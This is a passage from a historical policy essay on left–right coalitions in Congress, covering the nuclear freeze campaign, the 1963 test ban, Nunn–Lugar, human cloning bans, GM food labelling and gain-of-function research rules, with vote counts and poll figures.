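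Reagan's staff kept relations with the bishops cordial and said they disagreed with nothing in the letter. An anonymous memo circulated in the administration in December 1982 recommended a different response, "THE ABORTION ISSUE." The writer reasoned that bishops who wanted to talk about missiles and bishops who wanted to talk about abortion could not both set the agenda, and that Reagan agreed with the second group.

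Religious messengers had limited influence in the House. Henry Hyde of Illinois, a Catholic and the best-known opponent of abortion in Congress, led the fight against the freeze there. His Democratic challenger in 1982 argued that nobody who opposed the freeze could call himself pro-life, but Hyde won.

### Officials, foreign agents and missile defence

White House officials took the movement seriously in private. In April 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security challenge and opportunity. His deputy, Robert McFarlane, chaired a group with members from the CIA, the State and Defense departments and the military chiefs. McFarlane later told Wittner that he had asked them and their deputies to travel the country and argue against the freeze in public. The administration denied at the time that it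 was running a campaign against the ballot measures.

Red Cavaney, another aide, advised against mocking the freeze's supporters, because many backed it on moral grounds. He proposed that officials agree that nuclear war would be terrible and present Reagan's policy as the best way to prevent it. Reagan often did this. In April 1982 he began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told protesters that he was with them.

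Against Cavaney's advice, Reagan also said in October 1982 that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze, and in November that "foreign agents" had helped to start the campaign. When reporters asked for evidence, he cited two Reader's Digest articles and a report from the House Intelligence Committee. Edward Boland, the Democrat who chaired that committee, replied that the FBI and CIA had found no sign that the Soviets directed or manipulated the movement. The FBI's report, released in March 1983, supported Boland. The accusation did not lower support for the freeze in the polls, though it may have made it harder for Republican politicians to join.

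Reagan made his most original response on 23 March 1983, a week after the House had begun to debate the freeze again. He announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which he hoped would make the weapons "impotent and obsolete". Critics nicknamed it Star Wars. Many people had joined the freeze movement because they could not accept a peace that depended on threatening to kill millions. Reagan now agreed with them, and offered a remedy that did not require trusting the Soviet Union or giving up American weapons.

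The movement had to change its argument. A freeze was easy to explain on a doorstep, but the case against a missile shield involved lasers, decoys and whether an enemy could overwhelm it with more warheads. Most physicists who studied the plan doubted that it could protect cities. Maar argues that the announcement let the White House take over the campaign's momentum. In The Nation's *Remembering June 12*, Jonathan Schell, whose book *The Fate of the Earth* had helped to inspire the movement, accepts that co-opting it was a motive. But he also thinks Reagan sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and showed it at the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to do so.

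If the shield was meant to stop the freeze in the House, it failed, since the House passed the resolution six weeks later. It probably had more effect on voters who liked both the freeze and Reagan, because they could now tell themselves that he had a plan to end the danger.

### The House says yes, with exceptions

The 1982 elections added 26 Democrats to the House, and the freeze now had the votes to pass. Passing it took 42 hours of debate on six different days, according to Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*. Thomas P. "Tip" O'Neill, the Democratic Speaker, insisted that this was "not a Democratic issue". But when the committee's chairman moved to cut off most amendments, all 214 votes in favour came from Democrats, while 160 Republicans and 34 Democrats voted against.

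Opponents used the long debate to change the text. In March the House rejected an attempt to exempt Reagan's new weapons, but it later accepted, by 221 to 203, an amendment from Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat. The amendment would end the freeze if the two countries did not also agree on reductions within a period set by the negotiators. On 4 May the House passed the resolution by 278 to 149. Democrats voted 218 to 43 in favour and Republicans 106 to 60 against.

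More than a third of the Republicans who voted had therefore supported a freeze, but it was no longer much of one. According to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983), the United States could still:

- modernise and deploy its nuclear weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement
- replace weapons, missiles and aircraft one for one with others of the same type
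- build submarines, which the freeze left out
- put new missiles in Europe under a NATO decision of 1979, unless the superpowers agreed otherwise
- deploy new systems able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons while talks went on
- make safety improvements to its bombers
- take measures involving strategic systems to protect American lives

The resolution was also non-binding. Bob Michel, the Republican leader in the House, told members that "the pure 'freeze' has lost". In a statement (Reagan Library, 1983), Reagan welcomed the Levitas amendment but said he still could not support the amended resolution. Freeze supporters could claim a win, although the text favored their opponents.

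On 31 October 1983, the Republican-controlled Senate voted 58 to 40 to table Kennedy's freeze amendment, which killed it without a vote on the freeze itself. Only a handful of Republicans voted against tabling it, and about a dozen Democrats voted in favour. The senators also signalled support for a "build-down", in which each side would retire more old warheads than it added new ones, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983). William Cohen, a Republican, and Sam Nunn, a Democrat, had proposed the idea, and Reagan had adopted it. It gave senators another way to vote for arms control.

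### The missile and the election

Votes on weapons funding tested support for the freeze better than resolutions did. The MX was a new land-based missile with ten warheads, and a freeze would have stopped it. In December 1982 the House refused $988 million to build it, and 50 Republicans voted against their president. The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* described the vote as the first in memory by either chamber against a nuclear weapon. Geraldine Ferraro, a New York Democrat who had twice supported the missile, said she switched because she favoured the freeze. But many members also disliked the plan to pack the missiles close together in Wyoming, and others wanted to cut the budget deficit.

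Reagan then appointed a commission with members from both parties, led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft. It recommended putting the MX missile in existing silos and combining it with a smaller missile and a more flexible position in arms talks. The House approved the plan on 24 May 1983, twenty days after it passed the freeze, and Reagan thanked "Members of both parties" (Reagan Library, 1983). Some Democrats voted for both the freeze and the missile, since the freeze vote did not commit them to anything.

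Two years later, the Senate approved another $1.5 billion for the MX, with 45 Republicans and 10 Democrats in favor and 37 Democrats and 8 Republicans against (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Roll Call Approving $1.5 Billion for MX Missiles*). Later in 1985, Congress capped the number of missiles in silos at 50, half of what Reagan wanted. The cap needed Republican votes to pass the Senate.

By then the campaign had entered elections, as Forsberg had planned. Activists set up Freeze Voter '84, a political committee that raised money and organised volunteers for candidates. Most of the candidates it helped were Democrats, because few Republicans would still endorse the freeze. All the main contenders for the Democratic presidential nomination endorsed it, and the party put it in its platform. In October, a month before the election, Kennedy tried to attach the freeze to a bill to raise the government's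 debt limit, and the Senate again tabled it, by 55 to 42, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654* (1984).

Reagan took about 59% of the vote against Walter Mondale, the Democratic nominee. If the freeze was still about as popular as in 1983, and voters' views were close to those of the public as a whole, more than half of Reagan's voters must have supported it. They did not choose a president on that question, so candidates learned that they could safely oppose the freeze.

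News coverage had already declined, and internal organisational problems slowed the campaign further. In 1987 it merged with SANE, a disarmament group founded in the 1950s, and the combined organisation later took the name Peace Action. It now also works on arms sales and American foreign policy more broadly. When the United Nations held another special session on disarmament in New York in 1988, about 60,000 people demonstrated, according to the International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s*. The 1982 crowd had been more than ten times as large.

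### Did the freeze succeed anyway?

Congress never passed a binding freeze, and Reagan never negotiated one. Wittner still counts the campaign as a success. He argues that it forced Reagan to change first his language and then his policy, and that Gorbachev, who often met Western peace activists, took many of his ideas from them. By the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing and were cutting their arsenals.

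David Cortright, who ran SANE during those years, makes a similar case in *Peace Works* (1993), crediting citizen pressure with bringing Reagan to the negotiating table and limiting the MX. The sociologist David Meyer is more guarded in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990). He thinks the movement helped bring arms control back into ordinary politics, but that politicians adopted its language without most of its demands. Maar agrees about the politicians, and calls the campaign a victim of its own success.

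The rhetoric scholar J. Michael Hogan disputes how strong the movement was. In *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign* (1994) he describes it as largely a product of television, with wide but shallow support. Polls partly support his view. In a Newsweek poll in the spring of 1982, 60% favoured a freeze although 43% had not heard of the campaign, so many people were reacting to an appealing phrase. Most Americans also said they would not support a freeze that left the Soviet Union ahead, and Reagan told them this one would. The historian Christian Peterson, in *Ronald Reagan and Antinuclear Movements in the United States and Western Europe* (2003), argues that Reagan mostly followed his own course and used skilful public diplomacy to contain the protests.

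The evidence is strongest for an effect on Reagan's words and his willingness to negotiate. Five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, he began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war, and the following month he announced his proposal for talks on long-range weapons. In the autumn of 1983 he told George Shultz, his secretary of state, that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose abolishing all nuclear weapons to the Soviet leader. That remark, which Shultz reports in his memoirs, is hard to explain if the protests meant nothing to Reagan.

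The case that campaigning led to arms control treaties is much weaker for the later ones. In November 1981, before the American campaign had reached Congress, Reagan offered to cancel the new missiles for Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. NATO deployed them on schedule in 1983 despite enormous protests. The treaty that removed them came in 1987, after Gorbachev had taken power and the American movement had shrunk. Once Reagan had signed it, the Senate approved it by 93 to 5. Republicans could more easily support arms control from Reagan than a freeze that was a rebuke to him.

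### The test ban of 1963

The campaign against nuclear tests was about a harm that people could see. In 1954, radioactive ash from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific fell on a Japanese fishing boat. Later, scientists in St. Louis collected baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive element in fallout that the body stores in bones. Parents could want it out of their children's milk whatever they thought of the Soviet Union.

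The test ban could easily have become a partisan issue. When Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests, Vice-President Richard Nixon called the idea "catastrophic nonsense". Stevenson lost heavily, but the Republican who beat him, Dwight Eisenhower, opened talks on a test ban in 1958 and suspended American tests during them. When John F. Kennedy, a Democrat, took over the talks in 1961, he was continuing a Republican policy.

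Kennedy agreed on a test ban treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain in July 1963. Talks on a complete ban had stalled over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory, so the treaty allowed underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance.

The treaty still needed two-thirds of the Senate, and letters to Congress were heavily against it. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found SANE, organised a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban in close contact with the White House. Its chairman was James Wadsworth, a Republican who had negotiated on a test ban for Eisenhower. Business executives, union leaders, clergy and scientists joined, and the committee paid for advertisements and encouraged people to write to their senators. In Louis Harris's polls, public support rose from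 about half in July to about 80% in September. The signing of the treaty and Kennedy's speeches must explain some of that rise.

Kennedy also bought support from the military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed to the treaty on four conditions:

- an active programme of underground tests
- continued funding for the weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere if the Soviets broke the treaty
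- better ways to detect Soviet tests

Kennedy promised all this in a letter, and Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, read it aloud to his colleagues. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19. Democrats voted 55 to 11 in favour and Republicans 25 to 8. Most of the Democrats who opposed it were southerners, and the Republicans who opposed it included Barry Goldwater, the party's next candidate for president.

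Those conditions limited what the treaty achieved. Fallout declined, but the United States exploded more nuclear devices after the treaty than before it. The International Disarmament Institute says the treaty and the Vietnam War together took the momentum out of SANE and the movement against testing. People who wanted to stop the arms race, rather than the fallout, therefore won much less than one would expect from the treaty's 80 votes.

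### Nunn–Lugar, 1991

The other success involved no mass movement. In 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads on its territory. Sam Nunn, by then chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, proposed spending up to $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviets, including food and medicine. The United States was in a recession, and that November a Democrat won a Senate election in Pennsylvania by arguing that the federal government should look after people at home. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan within days.

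Nunn started again with Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana who was respected on foreign policy. Ashton Carter and other researchers at Harvard had just finished a study of what could happen to the weapons, funded by the Carnegie Corporation, a philanthropic foundation. They briefed senators from both parties in small private meetings. The new proposal offered up to $400 million to transport, store and destroy Soviet weapons, and its sponsors described it as cheap defence, not foreign aid. The Senate passed it by 86 to 8 on 25 November, less than two weeks after the first plan collapsed.

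President George H. W. Bush did not ask for the money or oppose it, and the law let him decide whether to spend it. Over the next two decades the programme helped to deactivate more than 7,500 warheads and helped Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up all the nuclear weapons they had inherited. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, they trimmed its budget and narrowed what it could pay for, but kept it going.

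| | Test ban treaty, 1963 | Nuclear freeze, 1982–84 | Nunn–Lugar law, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ask | End tests above ground and under water | End testing, production and deployment | Pay to secure and destroy Soviet weapons |
| What the US military would lose | Tests above ground | Nearly all its new nuclear weapons | A small part of its budget |
| The president | Negotiated it | Opposed it | Did not request it or fight it |
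| Main Republican messenger | Eisenhower's test ban negotiator | A senator known as a dove | A senator respected on foreign policy |
| Result | Senate approved, 80 to 19 | House passed a diluted text, Senate tabled it | Senate approved, 86 to 8 |

The most obvious difference is the president's position, since a stand from the White House tends to divide the parties. Reagan opposed the freeze because it would have stopped weapons in his own programme, so a better choice of spokesman could not have won him over. The organisers won public support by proposing a mutual freeze, putting their headquarters in the Midwest and keeping to one issue, but these choices could not remove the conflict with his programme.

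The narrower demand for limits on nuclear tests did better than the freeze. In 1984, the year it tabled the freeze for the second time, the Senate voted 77 to 22 for a non-binding resolution supporting such limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Urges Ratification of Nuclear Test Pacts*. In August 1992 it voted 68 to 26 to suspend tests for nine months and end them after 1996. Hatfield was again a sponsor. Seventeen Republicans voted in favour despite a White House veto threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. Bush signed the final version that autumn because it was part of a spending bill he wanted, which included money for a giant particle accelerator in Texas. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since.

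A president's opposition was therefore not enough to keep every Republican on his side once the Soviet Union had gone and the demand was only for an end to testing. But the test ban did not stay bipartisan. In 1996 Bill Clinton signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests, including underground ones, and in October 1999 a Republican Senate rejected it by 51 to 48, with only four Republicans in favour. Clinton had barely consulted Republican leaders, and several men who had run the weapons programme told senators they could not be sure old warheads would work without tests. Kennedy's 1963 treaty had avoided that worry by allowing underground tests to continue.

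## What became of the left–right alliances on biotechnology?

In June 1983, a month after the House passed the nuclear freeze, the evangelicals Jerry Falwell and Jim Wallis signed the same appeal to Congress for a ban on genetic engineering of the human germline, the cells that pass genes on to children. Falwell had opposed the freeze, while Wallis led Sojourners, a left-leaning Christian group that had campaigned for it. The heads of the Southern Baptist, United Methodist, Lutheran and Episcopal churches also signed, along with more than twenty Catholic bishops. Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* (1983) reported that no group of leaders so diverse had united behind a specific piece of social legislation that century.

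Jeremy Rifkin, an author and activist, wrote the appeal and recruited the signers. He ran the Foundation on Economic Trends, a small Washington group that fought the biotechnology industry for decades. He argued that a society that altered heredity to cure diabetes or sickle cell anaemia would have no logical place to stop, and would go on to correct short sight and left-handedness. He also thought that meddling with the variety of human genes might eventually lead to extinction.

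The signers had different reasons, which need not break up a coalition, but they also disagreed about what to ban. The appeal covered cures for inherited diseases as well as attempts to improve people. Yet according to *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* (Hilts, 1983), the spokesman for Falwell's organisation told the Washington Post that it would not object to eliminating Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder. A leading rabbi among the signers said much the same. The president of the Southern Baptists opposed even cures, and the Episcopal bishop described the appeal as a way to encourage discussion. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate in biology, asked why clergymen were willing to let future children suffer.

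Congress never passed the ban demanded in 1983. In 1995 Rifkin brought together more than 185 religious leaders to oppose patents on human genes and engineered animals, but Congress did not act on that either. It came closest to meeting the 1983 demand in December 2015, without any such coalition, when it added a sentence to a spending bill that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo. When Democrats on a House subcommittee dropped the sentence in 2019, members of both parties on the full committee put it back.

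### Two kinds of cloning

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They put the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, which holds nearly all the cell's genes, into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. The egg developed into an embryo with almost the same genes as the animal that supplied the cell.

A doctor could try to start a pregnancy with a human embryo made this way. Politicians called this reproductive cloning, or cloning for birth. A researcher could instead take the embryo apart after about five days to collect stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue. Supporters called this therapeutic cloning. They hoped to treat diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's with tissue that the patient's body would be less likely to reject because it carried the patient's own DNA.

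Almost nobody in American politics defended cloning for birth. In a Gallup poll in May 2001, 89% of Americans said the law should not allow human cloning. But cloning for birth and cloning for research both begin with making a cloned embryo, so Congress had to decide whether to ban that step or only the later step of putting the embryo into a womb. The broader ban would stop both kinds of cloning, while the narrower one would leave research alone. For people who believe that an embryo has a right to life, the narrower ban was worse than no ban, because it allowed scientists to make cloned embryos on condition that they destroyed them.

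The House voted on two bipartisan proposals on human cloning on 31 July 2001. Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, and Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, proposed to ban all human cloning, with up to ten years in prison and a penalty of at least $1 million. Jim Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Peter Deutsch, a Florida Democrat, proposed to ban only cloning to produce a child. The House rejected Greenwood's version by 178 to 249 and passed Weldon's by 265 to 162.

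National Journal's *What Cloning Has Wrought* (2001) describes the different reasons people had for supporting the total ban. Anti-abortion groups wanted to protect embryos. The United Methodist Church, which supported abortion rights, objected to the commercialisation of human life. Some environmental groups feared that cloning people would lead to more engineering of plants and animals, and some disability groups feared a society that tried to manufacture perfection. Judy Norsigian, co-author of the feminist health book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, worried about the women who would have to supply the eggs, and wanted a five-year halt to research cloning rather than a permanent ban. According to the conservative writer Wesley Smith, in the Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows*, 21 House members who voted for the Weldon bill had sided with the main abortion-rights lobby on at least three-quarters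 of the votes it selected.

Patients' groups, most scientists and the Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade association with more than 1,000 members, opposed the Weldon bill. Many abortion-rights groups also disliked it because they feared that a law protecting embryos a few days old could later be used against women.

### Rifkin's 68 names

The total ban then went to the Senate, which Democrats controlled. In November 2001 Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company, said it had cloned a human embryo. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, responded by trying to attach a six-month halt on all cloning to a bill on railway workers' pensions. His allies combined it with a proposal to drill for oil in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, one of the most partisan causes of the day. Rick Santorum, a Pennsylvania Republican, said the combination was meant to attract supporters of both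 measures. The Senate voted 94 to 1 to postpone the matter, according to California Healthline's *Senate Votes To Delay Human Cloning Debate Until January*. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, promised a separate debate in the spring.

In January 2002 Rifkin published a new statement supporting a ban on both kinds of cloning, with 68 signatories by most counts and 64 by his foundation's. Nearly all came from the left, including the historian Howard Zinn, the novelist Norman Mailer, the writer Naomi Klein and the director of an abortion-access project. The signatories acknowledged in the Foundation on Economic Trends' *Statement in Support of Legislation to Prohibit Cloning* (2001) that they might differ on "reproductive issues", but agreed that nobody should clone an embryo as a resource for experiments. They also objected to a market in women's eggs, patents on cloned embryos and commercial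 eugenics, meaning the sale of supposedly better genes.

A New York Times story about the alliance gave the statement wide attention, and several signers then said that they had not understood it. The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition*, an article in a liberal magazine whose writer favoured research cloning, tracked them down:

- Zinn regretted signing because he "didn't really know the issues".
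- Michael Lerner, editor of the Jewish magazine Tikkun, said he had endorsed more than he believed.
- Benjamin Barber, a political scientist, could not remember signing.
- Stanley Aronowitz, a sociologist, couldn't remember either, and said that if he had signed, he had acted too hastily because he got 100 emails a day.
- Quentin Young, a former president of the American Public Health Association, had misread the text and joined a rival petition in defence of research cloning.

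The National Right to Life Committee, the largest anti-abortion group, found the names useful anyway. It ran advertisements pressing North Dakota's two Democratic senators, Byron Dorgan and Kent Conrad, to back Brownback's bill, and told voters that environmental and women's health organisations outside the anti-abortion movement also supported the bill. Brownback made the same point on national television.

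Other critics on the left tried to distance themselves more from Senator Brownback. In March the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group, sent senators a letter with about 100 signatures asking for a permanent ban on cloning for birth and an indefinite moratorium on research cloning. Michael Walzer, editor of the left-wing journal Dissent, later said that the letter seemed to bring its signers "too close to Senator Brownback's position". The sociologist Herbert Gans withdrew his name, saying that anti-abortion groups had changed the petition's political meaning by using it for their own purposes.

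Left and right had campaigned separately, like the groups behind the Second Chance Act on prisoners, and Rifkin said he was "very uncomfortable" working beside people he disagreed with on so much else. Campaigning separately did not protect his signers, because anyone can cite a public statement. The prison reformers had also spent years learning what their partners wanted, whereas many of Rifkin's signers were busy people who had answered an email. The signers brought him prestige among left-wing readers, but few members or voters whom a senator from North Dakota would worry about.

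The compromise in the Center's letter, a moratorium, also had no sponsor. Leonard (2002) reported in the Boston Globe that Brownback, Edward Kennedy and Dianne Feinstein, who led the two sides in the Senate, all rejected the idea. The biotechnology industry regarded a moratorium as effectively a ban.

### Why Congress passed nothing

By May 2002 the Senate had two main bills. Brownback and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, wanted the House's total ban. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Feinstein, a California Democrat, wanted to outlaw only cloning for birth. President George W. Bush campaigned for the total ban, and his health secretary said he would recommend a veto of the Specter–Feinstein bill.

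Specter's side won over Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican and longtime opponent of abortion. His support made it easier for other abortion opponents to support research cloning, a role like the one Charles Colson had played on prisons. CuresNow, a group founded by Hollywood producers whose children had diabetes, paid for a television advertisement in Utah and assured Hatch that other groups would answer attacks from anti-abortion voters. Former President Gerald Ford and forty Nobel laureates also wrote in support of the research.

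The researchers' lobby also changed its vocabulary. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cloning Receives a Makeover*, its organisers decided in January to avoid the word "cloning", which made people think of a 1978 film about copies of Hitler. They spoke instead of "nuclear transplantation" and "regenerative medicine", and Specter soon told a hearing that therapeutic cloning "isn't cloning at all". Opponents spoke of "human embryo farms", and Bush used similar language. The choice of words probably mattered, because opinion was less settled on research than on cloning for birth. In a Gallup poll that May, 61% disapproved of cloning embryos for medical research, but the question used the two words that researchers were trying to avoid.

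Neither bill had the 60 votes it needed. Brownback's had the support of 42 senators, and Daschle estimated that nearly 60 supported allowing the research. A ban only on cloning for birth would also have had to pass the House, which had just rejected one, and survive Bush's veto.

Both bills would have banned cloning for birth, but anti-abortion groups preferred no law to one that allowed cloning for research, and their opponents preferred no law to one that banned it. The National Right to Life Committee told senators that the Specter–Feinstein bill would be "far worse than no legislation at all" and that it would count a vote for the bill against them, according to *U.S. Senate Braces for Historic Votes on Human Cloning* (2002) in the committee's newspaper, NRL News. The committee also argued, as did the Justice Department, that once laboratories were making cloned embryos, the police could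 not tell them from the embryos that fertility clinics transfer to patients every day.

The talks collapsed on 12 June over the order of voting. Daschle offered a vote on Brownback's bill, followed immediately by a vote on its rival. Brownback refused because he feared that if his bill lost, some of its supporters would vote for the rival to pass some restriction, according to California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*. He considered asking for a two-year moratorium only after that, which was close to what Norsigian and the Center had wanted in March. In July the president's bioethics council unanimously recommended a permanent ban on cloning for birth, and ten of the seventeen members who took a position on cloning for research wanted a four-year moratorium on it. The Senate held no vote on either idea.

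The House returned to the question twice, and the parties moved further apart.

| House vote | What the bill would ban | Republicans | Democrats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | All human cloning | 200 for, 19 against | 63 for, 143 against | Passed, 265 to 162 |
| February 2003 | All human cloning | 198 for, 16 against | 42 for, 139 against | Passed, 241 to 155 |
| June 2007 | Cloning for birth only | 14 for, 182 against | 190 for, 31 against | Failed, 204 to 213 |

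Rifkin's statement came six months after the first vote, so it cannot explain why 63 Democrats voted in favor. By the second vote, Democratic support had fallen by a third, partly because of retirements and elections, and the table contains no evidence that his signers won Democrats over. In 2007 most Republicans voted against a bill that would have outlawed a practice nearly all of them condemned.

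The United States still has no federal law that bans human cloning. About fifteen states ban cloning to produce a baby, the FDA says that nobody may attempt it without its permission, and a rule that Congress has renewed every year since the 1990s bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. The dispute faded mainly because researchers found a way in 2006 and 2007 to turn ordinary skin cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, which removed much of the reason to clone embryos.

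### Labels on genetically modified food

The campaign to label genetically modified (GM) food made a modest demand and had nothing to do with abortion. The FDA had decided in 1992 that GM crops did not differ enough from other crops to need a label. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans wanted GM food labeled, with little difference between the parties. Most scientific bodies considered the approved crops as safe as conventional ones, so campaigners relied largely on the argument that consumers had a right to know.

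In November 2012 California voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on many foods with GM ingredients. In September voters supported it by 61% to 25%, according to a poll for the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times. Monsanto, DuPont, PepsiCo and other companies then helped raise about $46 million against it, roughly five times what supporters had. Their advertisements focused on grocery costs, the risk of lawsuits and the measure's odd exemptions, such as those for restaurant food and meat. By late October the measure's lead had fallen to two points, and it lost by 51.4% to 48.6%. Washington State rejected a similar measure in 2013, and Oregon did so in 2014 by fewer than 1,000 votes.

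State legislatures were easier to win. In Maine a Republican representative, Lance Harvell, sponsored a labelling bill that passed the House by 141 to 4 and the Senate unanimously, and the conservative governor, Paul LePage, signed it in January 2014. But Maine's law, like an earlier one in Connecticut, would take effect only once enough other states had passed similar laws. Vermont's law had no such condition. The House voted 114 to 30 and the Senate 28 to 2 to require labels from July 2016, and the Democratic governor signed the bill in May 2014. Vermont has fewer than 650,000 people, but food companies did not want to print separate packets for it, or for each state that followed.

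The companies asked Congress to override Vermont's law, the same kind of preemption AI companies have since sought. They too sought support from both parties. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby, joined farm groups in the Coalition for Safe and Affordable Food, and Monsanto hired Blanche Lincoln, a former Democratic chair of the Senate Agriculture Committee, to lobby. Mike Pompeo, a Kansas Republican, sponsored their bill with G. K. Butterfield, a North Carolina Democrat. The bill banned state labelling laws and left federal labels voluntary. Campaigners for labels called it the DARK Act, for "Deny Americans the Right to Know".

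In July 2015 the House voted 275 to 150 for a bill to bar states from requiring labels on genetically modified food. Republicans voted 230 to 12 in favour, and Democrats voted 138 to 45 against. The industry had the support of about a quarter of the Democrats who voted, many of them from farming districts, while only a dozen Republicans sided with the labelling campaign.

In the Senate the campaign could rely on the filibuster. In March 2016 a similar bill from Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, got 48 of the 60 votes it needed. Only three Democrats supported it, and a few Republicans opposed it, including both senators from Alaska, where fishermen feared competition from GM salmon.

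Vermont's deadline was now less than four months away, and some companies, including Campbell Soup and General Mills, had begun to label their products nationwide. Roberts negotiated with Debbie Stabenow of Michigan, the senior Democrat on his committee. Their bill made disclosure compulsory across the country but let companies choose between words, a symbol and a digital code that shoppers scan with a phone. It also overrode state labelling laws immediately. The Organic Trade Association, whose members had been natural allies of the labelling campaign, endorsed the deal. Most of the campaign's other groups opposed it, arguing that few shoppers would scan a code and that the bill set no fines for companies that ignored it.

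The Senate passed the bill on 7 July 2016 by 63 to 30, with most Republicans and more than a dozen Democrats in favour. Vermont's senators, Bernie Sanders and Patrick Leahy, voted against it. The House passed it a week later by 306 to 117. The House had only 247 Republicans, so at least 59 of the votes in favour came from Democrats. Barack Obama signed the bill on 29 July, four weeks after Vermont's own law took effect.

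Federal labels became compulsory in January 2022. They use the unfamiliar word "bioengineered", and the rules exempt many products, such as refined sugar and oil, if tests cannot detect modified genes in them. The campaigners got more than the voluntary scheme the House had passed in 2015, and without Vermont's law they would probably have got nothing. But the industry replaced Vermont's clear label, which other states were ready to copy, with a weaker one nationwide. The industry's offer of this weaker label divided Senate Democrats, so the campaign no longer had the 41 votes to block a bill.

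### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Biologists call this gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new ability. The term also covers much harmless work, which has made rules for this research hard to write.

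In the summer of 2014, U.S. government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group (2014) then called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until somebody had weighed the risks against the benefits. They wrote that accidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week on average. Another group, Scientists for Science, replied that the benefits of such research often come late and unexpectedly, so accurate assessment is difficult, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*.

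This dispute was among experts. The parties took no part in it, and hardly any voters noticed the two government decisions on the research. In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new funding for some experiments with flu and the coronaviruses SARS and MERS while advisers studied the question. The first Trump administration lifted the pause in December 2017 and had officials review such projects individually.

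Covid ended the left–right alliances on biotechnology. The pandemic began in Wuhan, China, where a virology institute had received American money, through a nonprofit, for work on bat coronaviruses. Whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals remains in dispute. In 2021 Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, accused Anthony Fauci, who ran the agency that had funded the work, of paying for gain-of-function research there. Fauci denied it. Lockdowns and masks had already made him a hero to many Democrats and a villain to many Republicans, so the argument about laboratories became tied to people's opinions of him.

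Politicians were more divided than the public over whether the virus came from a laboratory. In a YouGov poll in early 2023, about 85% of Republicans and about half of Democrats thought it probably had. Congress still agreed on a limited measure in December 2022, when it barred the health department from paying for research on dangerous pathogens in countries that intelligence officials consider a concern. The provision came from a pandemic bill by Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, that passed as part of a year-end spending bill.

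In May 2024 the Biden administration issued rules that required special reviews for more kinds of experiment but were narrower than an earlier proposal that many scientists had criticised, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had helped start the Cambridge Working Group, gave the rules an A minus. He was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

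Paul's Risky Research Review Act would take decisions on federal money for high-risk research away from the agencies that fund it and give them to an independent board within the executive branch. He negotiated the text with Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who then chaired the Senate Homeland Security Committee, and the committee approved it by 8 to 1 in September 2024. Biosafety Now, a campaign group set up by scientists who want strict limits on such research, claimed a key role in rallying public support. The full Senate never voted on the bill. Paul reintroduced it in 2025, after becoming chairman, and the committee approved it that July by 11 to 2. All eight Republicans voted for it, as did the Democrats Peters, Maggie Hassan and John Fetterman.

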